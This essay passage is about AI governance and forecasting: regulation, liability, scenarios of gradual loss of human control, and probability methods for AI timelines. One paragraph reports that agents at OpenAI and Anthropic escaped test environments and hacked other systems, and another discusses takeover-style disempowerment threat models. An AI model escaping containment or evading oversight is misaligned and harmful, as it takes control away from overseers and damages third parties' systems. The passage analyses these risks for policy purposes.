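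Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. The American government has relied more on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December.

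It is too early to know whether any of this reduces harm. Makrehchi suggests watching whether audits and incident reports reliably make AI safer, or whether harm grows faster than oversight. An early test may come from incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies disclosed the incidents, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. But some lawyers argue that the European law exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing.

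After its eleven-day pause in September, OpenAI began running its most advanced training without live internet access, which shows how quickly a company can correct a problem it notices itself. Having few producers also speeds correction, because a company can change a model for all its users overnight, whereas New York had to bury its wires street by street. But no company can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

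Finding the cause of a harm may be harder with AI than it was with a live wire. When a chatbot user becomes delusional, a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused the delusion, made it worse or had nothing to do with it. A record of the conversation can help, as flight recorders help crash investigators. If thousands of AI agents at different companies together disrupted a market, there might be no single record to examine and no obvious company to sue.

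### Harms too large to learn from

Lawsuits make companies more careful only if the companies can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, and the company would have to pay for all of it, the measure saves the company $100 million on average and is worth buying. But a company with assets of only $1 billion can't lose more than that. The measure saves that company only $10 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

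Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers could estimate the risk and afford the loss. Fire insurers could estimate their risk from thousands of small fires. But private insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accidents, so in 1957 Congress limited the liability of companies that ran nuclear plants. The worst accidents with advanced AI would be at least as hard to insure, and some, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, might leave no court able to award damages.

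People can write a history of how their society controlled disruptive technologies only if that society has survived. Suppose there had been an even chance after 1945 of a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation. Historians in a world that escaped it would find the same record of successful control as historians in a world where such a war was never likely. This weakens Makrehchi's reason for taking some comfort from the fact that every great disruption so far, including nuclear weapons, eventually became governable. Jedlička also puts some weight on societies' past ability to correct themselves, but concedes that survivorship bias may exaggerate it.

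### Whether people would resist a gradual loss of control

Jedlička examines two accounts, both from 2025, of how humanity might lose control to AI without a sudden catastrophe. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer serve human interests. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could accumulate until society collapses.

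Jedlička objects that in these accounts each loss makes the next more likely and nobody pushes back effectively. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could grow much stronger, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise.

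People may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, so predicting superhuman AI could help prevent it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued to block further development of the most advanced models, which may be a small example of this. According to Claims Journal, the lawsuit cites AI company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

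The criticism is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which people lose power without resisting. But the historical examples show only that people resist, and resistance often fails. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines continued to spread.

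Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that AI would weaken what makes resistance effective. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Governments have some reason to listen to workers because they need the workers' taxes, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. If AI did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and operated the weapons, people would have much less power to object. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. The need for human labour was a support factor in every past case of successful mobilisation, so history cannot show how well mobilisation works without it.

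These levers may weaken at different rates. As long as some essential tasks still need people, those who do them can halt everything else, so electricians and dockers might gain bargaining power while AI takes over office work. Office workers would lose bargaining power earlier but could still vote. There could be a period when many people have strong reasons to resist and can still do so effectively. Its length would depend on how quickly AI took over the last essential tasks.

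Gradual harm also lacks the visible accidents and clear causes that helped make electricity and aviation safer. Jedlička argues that this may not prevent a backlash, because people act on their own interpretation of events. Whether AI caused lay-offs matters less than whom the public blames. That makes resistance more likely, but also more likely to have the wrong target, as when Edison encouraged New Yorkers to blame alternating current.

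Even a well-aimed backlash in one country may not slow AI elsewhere. Jedlička expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. If Dafoe is right, a country that restricts AI heavily will lose ground to the others and come under pressure to relax its rules, unless its rivals restrict AI too or the rules put it at little disadvantage. Safety rules helped the American aviation industry because passengers wanted safe aircraft. Europe's new powers may provide some evidence on whether the same is true of AI, by showing whether European firms that use closely regulated models keep up with their competitors abroad.

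## From judgements about mechanisms to a probability

An analyst who examines diffusion, automation and competition link by link ends up with judgements such as "this probably still holds" and "this has weakened", but a government deciding when to retrain workers needs a number. Probability theory can produce that number from the judgements, but the analyst still has to make them.

Let Y be the outcome and M the statement that the old mechanism still operates in the target. Then

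P(Y) = P(M) × P(Y | M) + P(not M) × P(Y | not M)

This is called a mixture because it weights two forecasts by how likely each is to apply. P(M) is the chance that the mechanism persists.

In an invented example, 20 per cent of comparable past technologies reached a certain level of adoption within ten years, and the forecaster thinks the need to reorganise firms held back the rest. If AI did its own integration, fitting itself into each firm's work, the forecaster would put the chance at 70 per cent. The forecaster gives the old mechanism a 60 per cent chance of persisting, so the forecast is

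0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40

That is double the historical rate, even though the forecaster thinks the old mechanism will probably persist.

The 20 per cent needs checking too, because a frequency can change while the mechanism stays the same. Suppose a third of the past technologies were cheap to adopt, and 40 per cent of these reached the level in time, compared with 10 per cent of the expensive ones. The average is 20 per cent, but the right figure for an AI product that is cheap to adopt is 40 per cent, which raises the forecast to 52 per cent.

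### Which input moves the answer most

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the old mechanism persists | 20% | 10% to 30% | 34% to 46% |
| Chance if AI does its own integration | 70% | 40% to 90% | 28% to 48% |
| Chance that the old mechanism persists | 60% | 30% to 90% | 55% to 25% |

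For a change of a given size, the historical rate has the largest effect on the forecast. Raising it by 10 points raises the forecast by 6 points, while the same change in persistence moves the forecast by 5. But the forecaster is much less sure about persistence, so in practice persistence matters most.

Persistence matters only if the two mechanisms lead to different outcomes. If the chance of the outcome with self-integrating AI were 25 per cent instead of 70, raising the probability of persistence from 30 to 90 per cent would only lower the forecast from 23.5 to 20.5 per cent. Two people who disagree about whether history applies should therefore first check whether their forecasts would change much if it didn't.

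The 70 per cent is the hardest input to defend, because no past technology did its own integration. It is also hard to learn from experience how to make such estimates, because if the old mechanism persists, nobody will find out whether 70 per cent was a good estimate for the alternative. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like this one among the remaining challenges.

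### Links that may fail together

Suppose adoption was also slow because people had to learn to use each technology, and the forecaster gives this link a 70 per cent chance of persisting. If the two links are independent, both persist with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The probability could be as high as 0.60, if the need to reorganise never persists without the need to learn, or as low as 0.30, if one link always persists when the other fails.

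A common cause is the usual reason for dependence. Very capable AI might remove both the need to reorganise and the need to learn. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes that capable. If it does, the links persist with probabilities of 30 and 45 per cent, and if it doesn't, with probabilities of 90 and 95 per cent. These average to the original 60 and 70. If nothing else connects the links, both persist with probability

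0.5 × (0.30 × 0.45) + 0.5 × (0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.50

It is often easier to estimate the chances in each of these two worlds than to guess directly how strongly the links depend on each other.

The forecast also depends on whether both old links are needed to keep adoption slow or either is enough. If the historical 20 per cent applies only when both persist, and the chance is otherwise 70 per cent, the forecast is 49 per cent if the links are independent and 40 per cent if they persist or fail together. If either link is enough, the figures are 26 and 35 per cent. Here, whether one or both links are needed matters more than whether the links are independent, and the assumption that either is enough may be more accurate for many firms. In the earlier example of a 24-month reorganisation, trials, negotiations and approvals still took nine months when technical work was much faster.

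### Updating on early evidence

Suppose a survey finds that half of AI adopters integrated it within six months. The forecaster thinks this result had a 30 per cent chance of occurring if the old mechanism persists and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of persistence falls from 60 per cent to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

and the adoption forecast rises from 40 to 49 per cent.

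Only the ratio of the 30 to the 60 matters. Even a striking result should not change the probability if it was equally likely under either mechanism. If the survey covered only eager early adopters, for instance, they might have integrated AI quickly under both. RAND's 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, says that current figures on adoption and productivity "cut both ways". If the forecaster thought flat productivity had a 90 per cent chance at this stage under the old mechanism and an 80 per cent chance under the new one, observing it would raise the probability of persistence only from 60 to 63 per cent.

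It is easy to count the same evidence twice. If a second survey of the same firms gets the same answer, the forecaster has learned almost nothing new, but treating it as independent would lower the probability of persistence again, from 43 to 27 per cent.

### How the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. If a forecaster divides the old mechanism into ten links and gives each a 90 per cent chance of persisting, the product is 35 per cent. But each number in the product should be the chance that a link persists given that the earlier ones have. If that chance is 90 per cent for the first link and 98 per cent for each later one, the product is 75 per cent. People make the same mistake when they divide a scenario of rapid change into many steps, multiply the probabilities without conditioning each step on the earlier ones, and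 conclude that the scenario is very unlikely.

A mixture can also leave out a mechanism. In the example, the old mechanism fails with probability 40 per cent, and the forecaster assumed that AI would then do its own integration. But a public backlash might create a new obstacle. If 10 of those 40 points go to a backlash, and the chance of reaching the adoption level is then only 10 per cent, the forecast falls from 40 to 34 per cent. Omissions can also make a forecast too slow. Biological Anchors, a model published in 2020 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put AGI around the 2050s. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it sooner, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find a new approach first.

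Forecasters can also go wrong by choosing the mechanism after seeing the answer. Depending on whether they expect slow or fast change, they can pick electrification or the smartphone as the precedent and give a plausible reason why its mechanism persists. Writing down all the candidate mechanisms and their weights before calculating anything helps prevent this. The AI Futures Project does something similar with forecasting methods. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it runs each method separately, combines the results in a weighted mixture and explains the weights, so readers can see which ones they disagree with. It gives most weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up coding.

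The result can also look more precise than it is. If all three inputs in the table move together to the ends of their ranges, the forecast runs from 13 to 72 per cent. As with the bounds discussed earlier, that range is more informative than a figure like 40.3 per cent, though anyone placing a bet still needs a single number. The wording of a question can also move an answer by decades. In a 2023 survey described in the RAND review, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

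### The record so far

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most people expected, but AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

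An older set of forecasts, collected from 169 superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament, had the same bias. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, and experts in the field gave 24.6 per cent. The forecasters overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

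The four AI misses are weaker evidence than they look. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, all four would happen together about three times in 100,000. But they all depended on the general pace of AI progress, so the chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent. Many of the misses in Todd's list were not independent either.

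Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who now speeds up every prediction to correct for the past 18 months may be overcorrecting.

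None of these scores directly measures anyone's ability to predict AGI. The RAND review notes that no forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved yet, and that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risks, so it gave little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust. The RAND review adds that influential models usually come from a single team or person and get little independent checking. It also warns that forecasters who share social networks and incentives may make the same errors. It rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones.

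### Wrong mechanisms or wrong rates?

A forecaster can understand how a process works and still misjudge its speed. Biological Anchors may be the clearest case. Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that Cotra was right about the mechanism, since AI did improve mainly because companies used more computing power. Cotra's main error was to assume that better algorithms would make computation about 30 per cent more efficient each year; the true figure was about 200 per cent.

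Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, its estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong too. Alexander thinks this hardly matters, because keeping only the most plausible of Cotra's estimates barely changes the model's result. Nobody can check how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds it.

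Revenue forecasts also underestimated the growth rate, but an out-of-date starting figure contributed as much to the error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, whose median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold. Either error alone would have made the forecast nearly 30 per cent too low.

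Some forecasting errors do seem to involve mechanisms. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. By his account, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Epoch AI found that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological and other weapons. In both cases, people expected an obstacle that was weaker than they thought, or absent.

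Todd's other explanation is harder to classify. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the faster one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar forecast from January 2026. It concerned the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the author raised this to 24 in case the trend had become faster. A month later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66, and the author's guess for the end of the year rose to over 100.

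The mixture formula averages the probabilities of an outcome, such as passing 60 hours, not the outcomes themselves. If one trend leads to 20 hours and the other to 80, and the two are equally likely, the forecaster should report an even chance of about 20 hours and an even chance of about 80. A forecast of 50 hours, the midpoint, would be wrong whichever trend continues.

It is also unclear whether the faster trend was a new rate or a new mechanism. Alexander links the jump in the length of tasks AI could complete to the arrival of thinking models around 2024. The pace may fall back if that was a one-off gain that developers will exhaust, or keep rising if AI now speeds up AI research. Both accounts fit the benchmark scores so far. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing how much models improve for a given amount of computing power and research staff, but companies keep much of this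 information private. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not rule out that some company had trained a much larger model in 2025 than the largest one they knew of.

The record contains even less evidence about the later links. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. But both the slow and the fast accounts of diffusion are consistent with small effects so far, so the forecaster in the adoption example has almost no reason to change the 60 per cent estimate because of those correct predictions.
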